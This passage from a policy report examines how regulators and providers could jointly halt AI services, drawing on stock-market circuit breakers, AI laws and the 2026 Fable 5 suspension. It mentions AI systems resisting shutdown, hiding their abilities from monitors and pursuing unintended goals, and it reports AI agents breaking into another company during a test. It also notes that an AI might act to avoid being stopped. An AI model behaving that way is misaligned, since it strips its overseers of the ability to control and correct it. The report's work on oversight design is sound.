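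| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | The provider must limit or stop the service, and regulators may order it stopped | A major security threat; a refusal to make corrections |
| California, AI Transparency Act | The provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours | The customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-made |

The older Korean law comes closest to what a joint halt needs. Under it, an agency could send the same request to several providers because people were in imminent danger, without first showing that each had broken a rule. But Perez doubts that it would work in a real emergency, because every central agency has the power and no dedicated body is responsible for using it.

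Article 93 of the EU AI Act is the only binding provision among the forty instruments that applies to general-purpose models, the kind behind most AI services. The article uses the word "request", but Perez notes that a provider that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before the Commission makes a request, its AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. This procedure is reasonable for a model that is too risky to remain on sale, but probably too slow for an attack already under way.

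Article 93 does not set out how to stop several providers at the same time. The Commission could presumably write to each of them on the same day. Elsewhere, the Act mostly requires companies to notify one another. A business that suspends a high-risk system tells the provider and the national authority, and a provider that takes corrective action tells its distributors and customers. Perez points out that nobody in this chain has to confirm that the system has stopped.

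Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026. A proposed amendment there would create a power to shut down data centres, which no law in Perez's survey covers. One data centre may hold machines from several companies, so a single order could stop more than one AI provider. It could also shut down bank or hospital computers in the same building, while a large provider might keep serving its customers from another country.

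### The AI Kill Switch Act

When the American government wanted to stop two Anthropic models in June, it used an export-control order. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) to replace such improvisation with a clear power. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), they call the use of export law awkward and say the bill addresses both that episode and the Hugging Face attack.

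The draft Lieu published covers an AI system if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing and the company offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to maintain the ability to stop the model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down completely. The Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year.

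The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act once a "covered incident" had occurred. The draft lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
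- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would then carry out the order, preserve the model and its activity records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would check this by audit or inspection. That goes further than the European rules, which don't require anyone to confirm a stop.

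A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A company that waited the full 48 hours to ask could be shut down for a week before receiving its first answer. It could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. The draft sets no expiry date for an order, whereas an SEC emergency order can last no more than 30 days.

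Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. That maximum is nearly fifteen times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from its system, but less than the daily revenue of one that earns more than $7.3 billion a year. A very large provider could therefore find it cheaper to pay than to stop, at least until the Attorney General obtained a court order. A penalty set as a share of revenue, like the European one, would avoid this.

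The draft bill allows the Secretary to give orders only to "the covered entity at issue". If attackers exploited a flaw in one provider's system, the Secretary could stop that provider but couldn't stop four others with the same flaw until each had a covered incident of its own. The bill therefore wouldn't create a joint halt, but it would help with one, because every large provider would have to build and maintain a way to stop.

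The bill also probably wouldn't have covered either of the episodes its sponsors mention. The way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models doesn't obviously match any of the four kinds of incident. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test, and the draft excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". A lawyer could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents broke into another company. Even so, the draft covers companies that make their technology available to others, and OpenAI's research model was for internal use. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the same doubt.

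The published draft is dated 13 July, ten days before the bill was introduced as H.R. 9917. Perez and Broadband Breakfast describe the same covered companies, penalties and exclusion for testing in the introduced bill, and neither mentions a power to stop several providers together. The bill was still in committee on 26 November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January.

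Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give the Secretary of Commerce a similar power. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The government could then act before anyone was hurt, but the power applies to development, and again to one company at a time. One of the bill's sponsors, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress might combine it with other AI bills for a vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

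### What stopped AI systems in practice

A legal power to order a halt is worth creating only if harmful systems keep running because no such power exists. Perez's study of 1,400 AI incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, found that most harmful systems kept running, and it also examined why. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex coded the reports separately, and Perez resolved their disagreements by rules he had set in advance. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

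The system was stopped in 241 of the remaining 1,213 cases. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76, government agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off access in 34. An automatic technical cutoff stopped the system in only 32.

Nothing stopped the system in the other 972 cases. Perez judged that a stop was available but unused in 340 of them. In 506, the technical means existed, but nobody had clear legal authority to use them or require their use. In the remaining 126, the means had not been built. On these figures, a lack of clear authority was about four times as common as a lack of technical means.

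The result was very different for agentic systems, which are the most likely to need a joint halt. Among these, the missing element was technical in 30 cases and legal in only five. The study's agentic category includes self-driving cars and robots as well as software agents. An official with the power to stop a swarm of agents could achieve little if the provider had no reliable way to stop them. For agentic systems, the Kill Switch Act's duty to maintain a working shutdown may matter more than its emergency orders.

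These numbers are uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80% of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. He also counted deepfakes spread through online platforms as a legal gap by definition. The database contains many of these cases, so this choice raises the legal share considerably, but pausing every AI provider would make no sense as a response to most of them. The database is less likely to include harms that somebody quietly prevented, so the true share of systems that someone stops is probably higher than 20%.

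### Misuse of the power against failure to use it

The 340 unused stops suggest that authority alone doesn't make people act. Perez gives an example from February 2026, when a man's clothing caught in the steps of an escalator at a Massachusetts station and began strangling him. Anyone there could lawfully have pressed the marked stop button, but people passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit worker stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later.

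Officials can hesitate too, especially when responsibility is spread among them. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, Europe's regulator on 12 March and the American regulator on 13 March. The American regulator was the last of the world's main aviation authorities to act, although it had clear legal power and was the only agency in charge. An American executive order of June 2026 divides AI security work among five senior officials without naming a leader. None of the five took part in stopping Anthropic's models that month.

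Critics worry more about officials who act too readily. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that a federal shutdown power was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency. He also expects companies to do the minimum the law requires and stop competing on safety. Part of this is a prediction that nobody can test yet, but the danger of misuse is real. The June order against Anthropic was never published, and its legal basis remains unstated. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". According to Perez, China's powers to suspend AI services are designed to control information. An American official might also be tempted to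 suspend a chatbot for what it says about the government.

A joint order is harder to use against one disfavoured company, since it also stops that company's rivals. An official could still target the company by stopping everyone and then granting a favoured rival an exemption to reopen first.

A joint order can also be challenged in court for treating every company as equally dangerous. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Department of the Interior stopped all deepwater drilling for six months. A federal court blocked the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that exploded. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. Perez recounts that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, new permits fell sharply and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. AI providers with no sign of trouble would make the same argument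 as the drillers. A law for joint halts would need to say when an official may stop companies that have done nothing wrong, such as when they share a flaw or when nobody can yet trace an attack.

An expiry date on halt orders would reduce the harm from misuse without making it harder to act. Suppose, using invented figures, that a joint halt does 1 unit of harm an hour and a serious attack does 10 units an hour until a halt stops it. A needless order that lasts a week does 168 units of harm, the same as hesitating for nearly 17 hours during a real attack. If orders expire after 24 hours, a needless one does only 24 units, the same as hesitating for less than two and a half hours. An official who is unsure therefore has much better reason to stop the services first and investigate afterwards if orders expire quickly.

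This works only if renewing the order is harder than issuing it. An official who could reissue it every morning would face no real limit, and the drilling case shows how easily a department can replace one order with another. Renewal might require published reasons and the agreement of someone outside the official's department, much as the SEC can't close the whole market unless the President allows it. Courts could then examine any halt that lasted more than a day or two. A 15-minute halt would end before a court could review it, so the safeguard for halts that short has to be a trigger that everyone has examined beforehand.

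## Carrying the halt to every provider

A halt is complete only when every company it covers has received the order and acted on it. American exchanges send the order through a chain of automatic messages and use one conference call to reach the part of the market that the messages don't. AI providers appear to have no such shared channel, and their models often run on machines they don't own.

### How the stop signal travels

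American exchanges jointly run two systems, called processors, that combine prices from every exchange into shared data feeds. One operates under an agreement called the CTA Plan and covers shares listed on NYSE and several smaller exchanges. The other covers shares listed on Nasdaq. The MWCB Working Group describes how a 7% fall in the S&P 500 becomes a halt:

1. At 7:00 a.m. and again at 8:00 a.m., the CTA processor works out the day's three thresholds from the previous close and sends them out on both feeds.
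2. From 9:30 a.m. it receives a new index value every second. The values arrive through Cboe, which sends them from two data centres and keeps a third feed as a backup. The processor reads all three.
3. When the index is down 7%, the processor issues a breach message, which goes out on both feeds.
4. Each listing exchange sends a separate halt message for every share listed on it.
5. The options exchanges stop trading when the halt messages reach them.
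6. CME, the futures exchange, doesn't subscribe to the share feeds. Its staff hear about the breach on a conference call and stop trading by hand.

By the fourth step, everyone has already received the breach message. The step is mainly useful later, because one exchange then makes the final decision on when each share may trade again.

Exchanges differ slightly in how they respond, according to the CTA Plan's *SIP Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Overview*. Nasdaq and NYSE stop all trading when the breach message arrives. Cboe halts its own listed shares first and then the rest. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), whose corresponding rule covers trades away from the exchanges, keeps its reporting systems open during the halt so that brokers can report earlier trades. The systems reject any trade timed during the halt, so a broker who kept trading privately would have no proper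 way to record the deal.

### How the signal worked in March 2020

The automatic part of the chain worked on all four days when the market halted. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading in what the Working Group calls a timely manner. The exchanges were judging their own system, though nobody seems to have disputed that assessment. Trading also stopped in about 900,000 options series, each a contract with its own price and expiry date.

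Some options trades still went through after the halts had begun. The exchanges cancelled about 5,000 of them over the four days, some 4,800 on Nasdaq's options markets and 180 on NYSE's.

The futures market was slower to halt. CME stopped trading about a minute after each breach, and it cancelled none of the roughly 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. That isn't many contracts, but the delay came at the one step that depended on people talking to each other, and the Working Group did not recommend replacing that step.

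The call, known as the Intermarket Bridge, was well organised. When prices made a halt look likely, NYSE opened the line and emailed a standing list of people at the stock and futures exchanges, FINRA, the SEC, the CFTC and the clearing houses, which settle trades. On each of the four days, the line was open before the index reached the threshold and stayed open until every share was trading again. On 16 March the index crossed the threshold one second after the market opened, so a call that began with the breach would have been too late to help. Falling prices overnight had given NYSE some warning that day, but a sudden mid-afternoon crash might give it much less.

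AI providers would have more reason than exchanges to worry about stopping a minute late. A provider that answers 5,000 requests a second (an invented figure) would answer 300,000 in the minute CME took to stop. An exchange can cancel a late trade and return both sides to where they were, but a provider can't take back instructions that somebody has already read or restore files that an agent has deleted from a customer's computer.

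### What rehearsals found

The processors test the circuit breaker four times a year. Each exchange and FINRA must take part in at least two of the tests. Trading firms were mostly free to stay away until 2018, when NYSE began requiring some of them to join one test a year. The Working Group wanted the other exchanges to adopt the same requirement.

In 2019 the exchanges prepared to rehearse the morning after a 20% fall, which closes the market for the rest of the day. While preparing, they discovered that they had different plans for reopening. Some would have started with early-morning trading, and others would have waited until 9:30 a.m. They also found that the CTA processor was set to reject trade messages from a listing exchange during a halt. Closing prices counted as trade messages, so the processor would have rejected the official closing prices on a day when the market closed early.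 The exchanges had fixed both problems by March 2020, when the first real halts in more than twenty years took place.

Trading firms told the Working Group that the first halt caused some confusion despite the rehearsals, because exchanges had different rules on entering and cancelling orders while trading was stopped. The firms had learned the differences by the later halts.

### Trading that the halt doesn't reach

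The market-wide circuit breaker works only during the regular session, from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. Outside those hours, related products can stop at different points. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, gives examples from March 2020. On several nights, E-mini futures fell to their 5% limit and could go no lower, while a large fund that tracks the same index kept falling. Their prices moved more than 2% apart. The fund's share of trading in the two products rose from about 4% to 20%, because traders who could switch to the fund did. Each time the limit came off in the morning, the futures dropped to match the fund.

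Optiver makes money from open markets and would prefer that futures never got stuck. But its price data suggest that stopping only one of two close substitutes moves some of the business to the other and leaves people who can't switch unable to protect themselves. Optiver proposed extending the market-wide halt to the early-morning and evening sessions.

The exchanges have instead extended the trading day. *Why 23-Hour Trading Won't Upend Securities Event Studies* (Walia, 2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that five of them (Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, Cboe EDGX, MEMX and 24X National Exchange) had conditional approval to begin overnight trading, from 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m., on Sunday 6 December. With the existing sessions, this makes a 23-hour day, five days a week. The main New York Stock Exchange is keeping its old hours. Brokers such as Robinhood and Charles Schwab already offer night trading through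 systems outside the exchanges, according to Mint's *Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, and more*.

The market-wide halt covers six and a half hours a day, which was about 41% of Nasdaq's old 16-hour day and is about 28% of a 23-hour one. It covers a far larger share of the trading volume, because the exchanges expect most trading to stay in the regular session.

At night, price bands for individual shares take the place of a market-wide halt. Under the SEC order that approved them, the lower band is 20% below the official close or the last ordinary-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower. If a share closes at $100 and slips to $90 by 7:45, it can fall as low as $72 overnight. The bands end at 4:00 a.m. so that prices can respond freely to company news released before the regular session.

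Every share in the S&P 500 could therefore lose 19% in one night without stopping the market, although a listing exchange could still choose to halt individual shares. If CME has kept the 7% overnight limit it adopted in 2020, futures would reach that limit long before then, and their prices would diverge from share prices again, as they did in March 2020. The exchanges describe the bands as a first phase and plan to revise them once they have data on night trading.

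The American rule doesn't bind exchanges abroad either. A company listed in both New York and London can still trade in London during an American halt, unless the London exchange halts it for its own reasons. Other countries have their own circuit breakers, triggered by their own prices. In October 2026, after a surprise result in Brazil's presidential election, opening prices pointed to a fall large enough to trigger the country's first market-wide halt since March 2020, Optiver reports.

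### What the June 2026 suspension reached

The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is the nearest thing to a trial of an AI stop signal, though only one company had to obey it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It barred foreign nationals from accessing the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company couldn't check who was foreign, it suspended access worldwide.

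A provider can narrow a halt only by using distinctions its systems can already make. It can probably tell a paying business from a free account, or a request to run a tool from a request for text. If a joint halt is to spare certain users, providers will need to identify them beforehand.

The Estonian news site am.ee reports in *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* that when the stop took effect, conversations already running on Fable 5 ended with an error. New conversations started on the customer's default model or on Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Requests from other companies' software failed until those companies chose a different model.

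Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Fable 5 through their cloud services. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026), a Greek technology news article, that buying it from two or three of them gave a customer no protection from the halt, because the order applied to the model's maker. For a model whose files are unpublished, then, an order to the maker is a fairly effective way to halt access across providers.

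The cloud companies still had their own work to do after Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's services on 1 July. On 4 July, The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) described the model's return to the three clouds as still in progress. A maker's instruction to stop might likewise take longer to reach customers through a reseller than through the maker's own app.

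Anthropic based its objection about comparable models on its own tests. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 could all find the same software flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one working demonstration of an attack. If those results are right, Anthropic was moving customers from the banned model to another that could do the same, and a halt aimed at this technique would have had to cover older models too.

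### Who can stop an AI service

AI providers could copy the two-stage signal that exchanges use. A shared monitor or an official would send one breach message to every provider. Each provider would then send a halt message for each of its models to everyone who runs or resells that model, as a listing exchange does for each share it lists. A cloud company that sells models from six makers would know whose instruction to follow for each one.

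The table sets out how far such a message could reach.

| Where the model is working | Who can stop it | What might carry on |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own app and programming interface | The provider | Programs that customers have already built with its answers |
| A cloud company that resells the model | The cloud company, on the maker's instruction or an official's | The service, until the cloud company acts |
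| Another company's product | The provider, by refusing the product's requests | The product, if it switches to a model outside the halt |
| An agent in the middle of a task | The provider, by ending the session | Programs the agent has started on other machines |
| An open-weight model on rented machines | The company that rents them out, if it knows what is running | Copies on other machines |
| An open-weight model on its user's own machines | The user | Everything, if the user refuses |
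| A foreign provider's service | The provider or its government | Service to customers in the country that ordered the halt |

A handful of organisations control the first four rows, so a central message could stop most of that activity. Products are the hardest of the four to predict. A company whose customer-service program depends on a suspended model may have set it to try a second model automatically, then a third. The program stops if the halt covers all three models, but if the third is left out, the company's business moves there.

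Stopping an agent partway through a task can itself cause damage. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database and has deleted half of the old ones when its session ends. The deleted records may be safe in the new database, but someone will have to check. Providers could reduce this damage by giving agents a minute or so to finish the current step and record where they stopped. That would be reasonable if the emergency were a flaw in shared software, but a bad idea if the agents were causing the harm.

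The maker of an open-weight model cannot recall it after release, but a company that rents out machines can cut off customers who use them to run the model. Rented machines probably account for much of the heavy use, because few people own enough chips. The rental company may not know which model a customer is running, though, and customers have good reasons to keep that private. The company would need a way to find out or a rule requiring customers to declare it.

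The June order applied to an American company, so its customers abroad lost service too. According to am.ee, Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said the pause had affected British customers and raised the question of technological sovereignty. An American order could not have stopped Kimi K2.7 in the same way. American officials could try to block its website or keep American cloud companies from hosting it, but a determined user could probably still reach a copy abroad.

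### The technology for stopping machines directly

If the companies that run AI models refuse to stop them, a government would have to act on the computers instead. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists ways to do this and grades how ready each one is. High readiness means that no technical obstacle remains, medium means that considerable work remains, and low means that no working prototype exists.

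| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Monitoring or restricting chips at the data centre | High |
| Limiting the release of open-weight models | High |
| Protecting a model's files from theft | Medium |
| Restricting chips through software | Low |
| Restricting chips through features built into them | Low |
| Making models that run only on particular hardware | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting personal computers | Low |

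The three researchers call the grades preliminary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, but the grades are unfavorable to a halt, which makes them more believable.

The measures at the top of the table are blunt. Cutting power to a data centre needs no new technology, but it stops service for every customer in the building. More precise methods, which might stop one system while leaving a hospital's system next to it running, mostly don't exist. Limiting open-weight releases is also easy, but only for future models, since it doesn't affect files that people have already downloaded.

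Barnett and colleagues also consider emergencies. If a dangerous system is running only in data centres, they think shutting it down would be fairly straightforward once someone had found the right machines, perhaps from their IP addresses. If it has spread to personal computers, finding every copy could be impossible. They mention shutting down parts of the electricity grid or disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic weapons, but doubt that even this would work. Either would do enormous harm to everyone else. They also recommend circuit breakers in power grids, supply chains and stock markets to limit the damage from an AI system that nobody has managed to stop.

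Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button" that governments could use to prevent very large training runs. Several of its parts would act on the chips themselves:

- **A computing cap** would shut down a chip or block its work after a set number of calculations. The secure hardware for this would take several years to develop, and a developer might get round the cap by splitting one large job into many small ones.
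- **Offline licensing** would give each chip a limited allowance. When the allowance ran out, the owner would need a new licence from a regulator. A simple version could arrive within about a year through updates to existing chips, but skilled users might forge licences or tamper with the update.
- **A fixed set** would limit how many chips can work closely together. Recent methods for training across distant sites have already made this less useful.
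- **Model locking** would encrypt a model's files so that they ran only on approved chips. It could take one to five years to develop and wouldn't restrain the company that trained the model.

Most of this is a poor fit for a running service. A limit on connections between chips barely affects a model small enough to serve customers from a few of them. Licensing is the closest fit, since a chip without a licence can't serve customers either, but it would take effect slowly. If each licence lasted a week, with expiry times spread evenly, and a regulator stopped renewing them during an emergency, half the chips would still be running after three and a half days.

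If licences lasted one hour, every chip would stop within an hour of the licensing office ending renewals. But each chip would need 168 renewals a week, and if the office's computers failed for an hour, every AI service that relied on those licences would stop by accident. Exchanges avoid this problem by trading until they receive a halt message, but an exchange that misses the message keeps trading.

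Providers that are willing or legally bound to join a halt need almost none of this equipment, because they can already refuse requests, as Anthropic did within hours of receiving a letter. Special chips matter for the companies and countries that don't take part, and the technology is least ready for that use.

### How much use a partial halt removes

A designer can't tell from a halt's coverage alone how much AI use will stop, because some users may switch to providers outside the halt. Suppose, using invented figures, that the participating providers handle 85% of all AI use. If a fifth of that demand moves to the outsiders, they go from handling 15% of the original total to 32%, and overall use falls by only 68%.

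| | Before the halt | During the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Providers in the halt | 85 | 0 |
| Outsiders | 15 | 32 |
| Total use | 100 | 32 |

The outsiders' business more than doubles, so total use falls only to 32% of normal. The halt seemed to cover 85% of use, but it removes 68%.

Let *c* be the coverage and *a* the share of displaced demand that outsiders absorb, both as fractions. The remaining use is 1 − *c* + *ac*, and the outsiders' business grows to 1 + *ac*/(1 − *c*) times its normal size.

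| Coverage | Displaced demand that outsiders absorb | Use that remains | Outsiders' business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | None | 15% | Unchanged |
| 85% | 10% | 23.5% | 1.6 times normal |
| 85% | 20% | 32% | 2.1 times normal |
| 95% | 20% | 24% | 4.8 times normal |
| 85% | 60% | 66% | 4.4 times normal |

Raising coverage from 85% to 95% would reduce the use that continues during a halt from 32% to 24%, but it would require persuading providers with two-thirds of the business still outside the halt to join. Halving the share of halted demand that moves to outside providers, from 20% to 10%, would reduce use about as much. It would also make staying outside less profitable, whereas raising coverage would make it more profitable for the few providers still outside.

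Computing capacity partly limits how much demand can move. To go from 15 to 32, the outsiders would need more than half of their computing to be idle on an ordinary day. Otherwise, they would have to turn people away or rent more machines. Cloud companies that take part in the halt could agree not to rent outsiders any extra computing until it ends. The share that moves may well be below a fifth in the first hour and would probably rise over several days as customers adapted and outsiders expanded.

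People who misuse AI may be more eager to switch than ordinary customers. Suppose 60% of them move, as in the last row, while 20% of everyone else does. Ordinary use then falls by 68%, but misuse by only 34%. Misuse would also about double as a share of the outsiders' requests, and the outsiders may have weaker safeguards.

A joint halt works much better when the danger comes from the covered models themselves. If a group of agents built on those models is out of control, the agents can't switch to another provider's model unless someone has set them up to do so. The same halt, which stops 68% of use, might then remove nearly all of the danger. A designer should therefore estimate coverage separately for each kind of emergency, and may find that a joint halt is worth the disruption for some kinds but hardly for others.

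### What a drill should test

Exchanges can rehearse halts at weekends, when nobody is trading. The 2019 test, its follow-up in September 2020 and the industry test of April 2026 all took place on Saturdays. AI services never close, so a full rehearsal would cut off real customers. Providers could avoid most of the disruption by offering a small dummy model through all the usual channels, including cloud companies and a few test products, and halting it several times a year.

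The most useful measurement would be the time between the breach message and the dummy's last answer anywhere. Independent testers should measure this from outside by sending requests through every channel throughout the drill. NYSE accepts a firm's word that it took part or tried to, which is a rather weak check for a service that outsiders can easily test. Each answer should carry a reliable timestamp, as with FINRA's rule on trade times, so that anyone can see which answers came after the halt began.

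Some drills should take place at night or on a public holiday, without warning to the staff on duty, because the slowest step in March 2020 was a person listening to a call. Others should disable the main channel to test the backup. Providers should also occasionally be sent a forged halt message that they have to reject, because someone who could fake the signal could shut down most AI services without attacking any of them.

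Testers should have agents running long tasks on the dummy when the halt begins. Afterwards they could check whether each agent's records show which steps it had completed, and whether any program it started was still running. They should also check which products built on the dummy quietly switched to another model.

A dummy can't test whether a company knows about everything it is running. In July, for example, OpenAI overlooked a version of its research model. Each provider should therefore compare its list of running models with what its chips are doing, including internal tests. An AI system might also act to avoid being stopped, so the stop control should sit on separate machines that the provider's agents can't reach. Every drill should check that the agents still can't reach those machines.

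## Keeping essential services running and restarting the rest

A trading halt delays trades, but nobody loses their shares. ThinkAdvisor's *CME Restarts Most Operations After Hours-Long Outage* (2025) reports that a cooling fault at a Chicago data centre stopped CME's futures and options trading for hours on 28 November 2025. Traders faced losing a session's trading in millions of contracts. Some may have lost money because they couldn't protect themselves against price changes, but they still held the same contracts when trading resumed.

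An AI suspension stops work that people need done, and the work keeps arriving. Suppose, using invented figures, that a support desk receives 1,000 messages an hour and can answer 1,200 with AI but only 200 without it. After a three-hour halt, 2,400 messages will be waiting. When the service returns, the desk can clear only 200 of them an hour on top of the new ones, so it needs another 12 hours to catch up.

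Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 was a mild case of this. Fable 5, which Anthropic said had reached hundreds of millions of people, was unavailable for more than 18 days. But both models were only days old, and Forrester's *Total Recall* judged serious harm to businesses unlikely because most had not yet built either model into their products. Anthropic's other models also kept working. A joint halt could suspend models that companies have relied on for much longer, and the obvious replacements would stop at the same time.

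Cybersecurity teams probably lost more than most users when Mythos 5 was removed. Anthropic had given the model to a small group of them for defensive work, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that removing it weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

### Three ways to limit the harm

**Exempting essential users.** Hospitals and emergency services could keep the full service while everyone else waits, but they would still be using a faulty system. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which essential users kept their access and kept getting strange answers. An exemption is safer when the danger comes from misuse by unknown customers, though it would give attackers a good reason to steal an exempt account.

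The list is also hard to write. A hospital may depend on a scheduling company that buys its AI through a cloud provider, so the exemption has to cover all three. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that when the American government began to relax its order on 26 June, it cleared more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5. Other users didn't know when they would be cleared, and European officials complained about depending on decisions in Washington. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could change the list at any time. If providers and officials drew up such a list before an emergency, the people left off it could at least object or make other plans.

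**Falling back to an older model.** Some organisations were able to keep using an older model in June because the order covered only the newest versions. About 200 had received an earlier version, Mythos Preview, and some of them kept it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Cisco and the security company Dragos confirmed that they had kept it. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access, but Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order* says ENISA had only been invited to join. It wasn't clear how Anthropic decided which organisations kept the model.

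Switching to an older model does not remove a fault that both models share, as may have happened with Claude Opus 4.8 in June. Somebody therefore has to test the older model for the fault before relying on it. Providers would also have to keep the older model ready to run, and it will not be able to do some of the work.

Providers already ration use. When Fable 5 returned, subscribers on several paid plans could use up to half their weekly allowance on it until 7 July. In an emergency, a provider could slow its service by cutting everyone to a tenth of their normal rate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed nearly 13 hours to gain control of several groups of machines. At a tenth of the speed, that would have taken about five days, and Hugging Face cut the agents off after two days.

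However, an attacker with ten accounts could make up the lost speed. Slowing is also useless when a single answer can do the damage, for example by supplying the missing step in making a pathogen.

| Protection | Who keeps a service | Danger that remains | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempting essential users | A named list, in full | The fault itself; stolen or misused accounts | Misuse by unknown customers |
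| Older model | Everyone, with weaker results | Any fault the older model shares | A fault that arrived with a new model |
| Slower service | Everyone, with delays | Harm from a single answer; attacks spread over many accounts | Fast attacks that take many steps |

Providers could combine these. Hospitals might get a tested older model at full speed while other customers get it slowly or wait.

### How shares reopen

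During a market-wide halt, exchanges collect orders for the restart. The MWCB Working Group reported that on 18 March 2020 three of Cboe's four exchanges accepted new orders throughout the halt, while the fourth accepted orders for the shares it lists only in the last five minutes.

Each share's main listing exchange then holds an auction. When NYSE's computers run the auction, they look for the price at which the most shares can trade, according to NYSE's *Floor Reopen FAQ*. Suppose a share last traded at $100 and these orders arrived during the halt.

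| Price | Shares buyers would take | Shares sellers would sell | Shares that would trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $91 | 900 | 250 | 250 |
| $92 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| $93 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| $94 | 300 | 500 | 300 |
| $95 | 300 | 800 | 300 |

The auction price is $93, because 500 shares can trade there and no more than 300 at any other price.

Exchanges also limit how far the price can move in the auction. Nasdaq first sets the limits 5% above and below the last sale, here $95 and $105, according to its *MWCB FAQ*. Since $93 is below the bottom limit, Nasdaq would extend the halt in that share by five minutes and lower the bottom limit to $90. If the orders hadn't changed by then, the share would open at $93. Nasdaq also extends the halt if too many orders to buy or sell at any price remain unmatched. NYSE's limit in a computer-run auction after a market-wide halt is 10%, so the same share could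 open there at once.

Nasdaq adopted its extensions only after March 2020. The Working Group found that funds without extensions had been more likely to hit another pause within half an hour of reopening, which suggests that the extra minutes are useful. If a share listed on NYSE still hasn't reopened by 3:50 p.m., the exchange cancels the orders meant only for the reopening auction and prepares for the closing one, according to NYSE's *MWCB FAQ*.

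Since 12 October 2020, trading in the main index futures has been set to resume 10 minutes after a halt begins, five minutes before the first shares can reopen, according to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The price of an index future shows roughly what investors now think the whole market is worth, which helps people decide what to bid for individual shares. The March 2020 halts came before this change, but every share in the S&P 500 still reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each 15-minute halt.

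### Why AI has no equivalent of the auction

An auction can restart trading because each trader already knows how much they would pay, and the exchange only has to collect that information. Nobody needs to know why prices fell or whether the cause has gone away.

AI customers don't have the information a provider needs to restart. A long queue of customers shows demand for the service but doesn't show that it is safe. Someone has to find the fault, repair it and test the repair. This may take days, and nobody can know at the start how many. If several providers have stopped, each may need a different repair.

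Providers could reopen a repaired service to testers first, roughly as futures return early after a market halt. The testers would try to get round the repair before the public returned. Trusted customers such as hospitals would be less useful as a trial group, because they have no reason to attack their provider's safeguards.

### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were withdrawn

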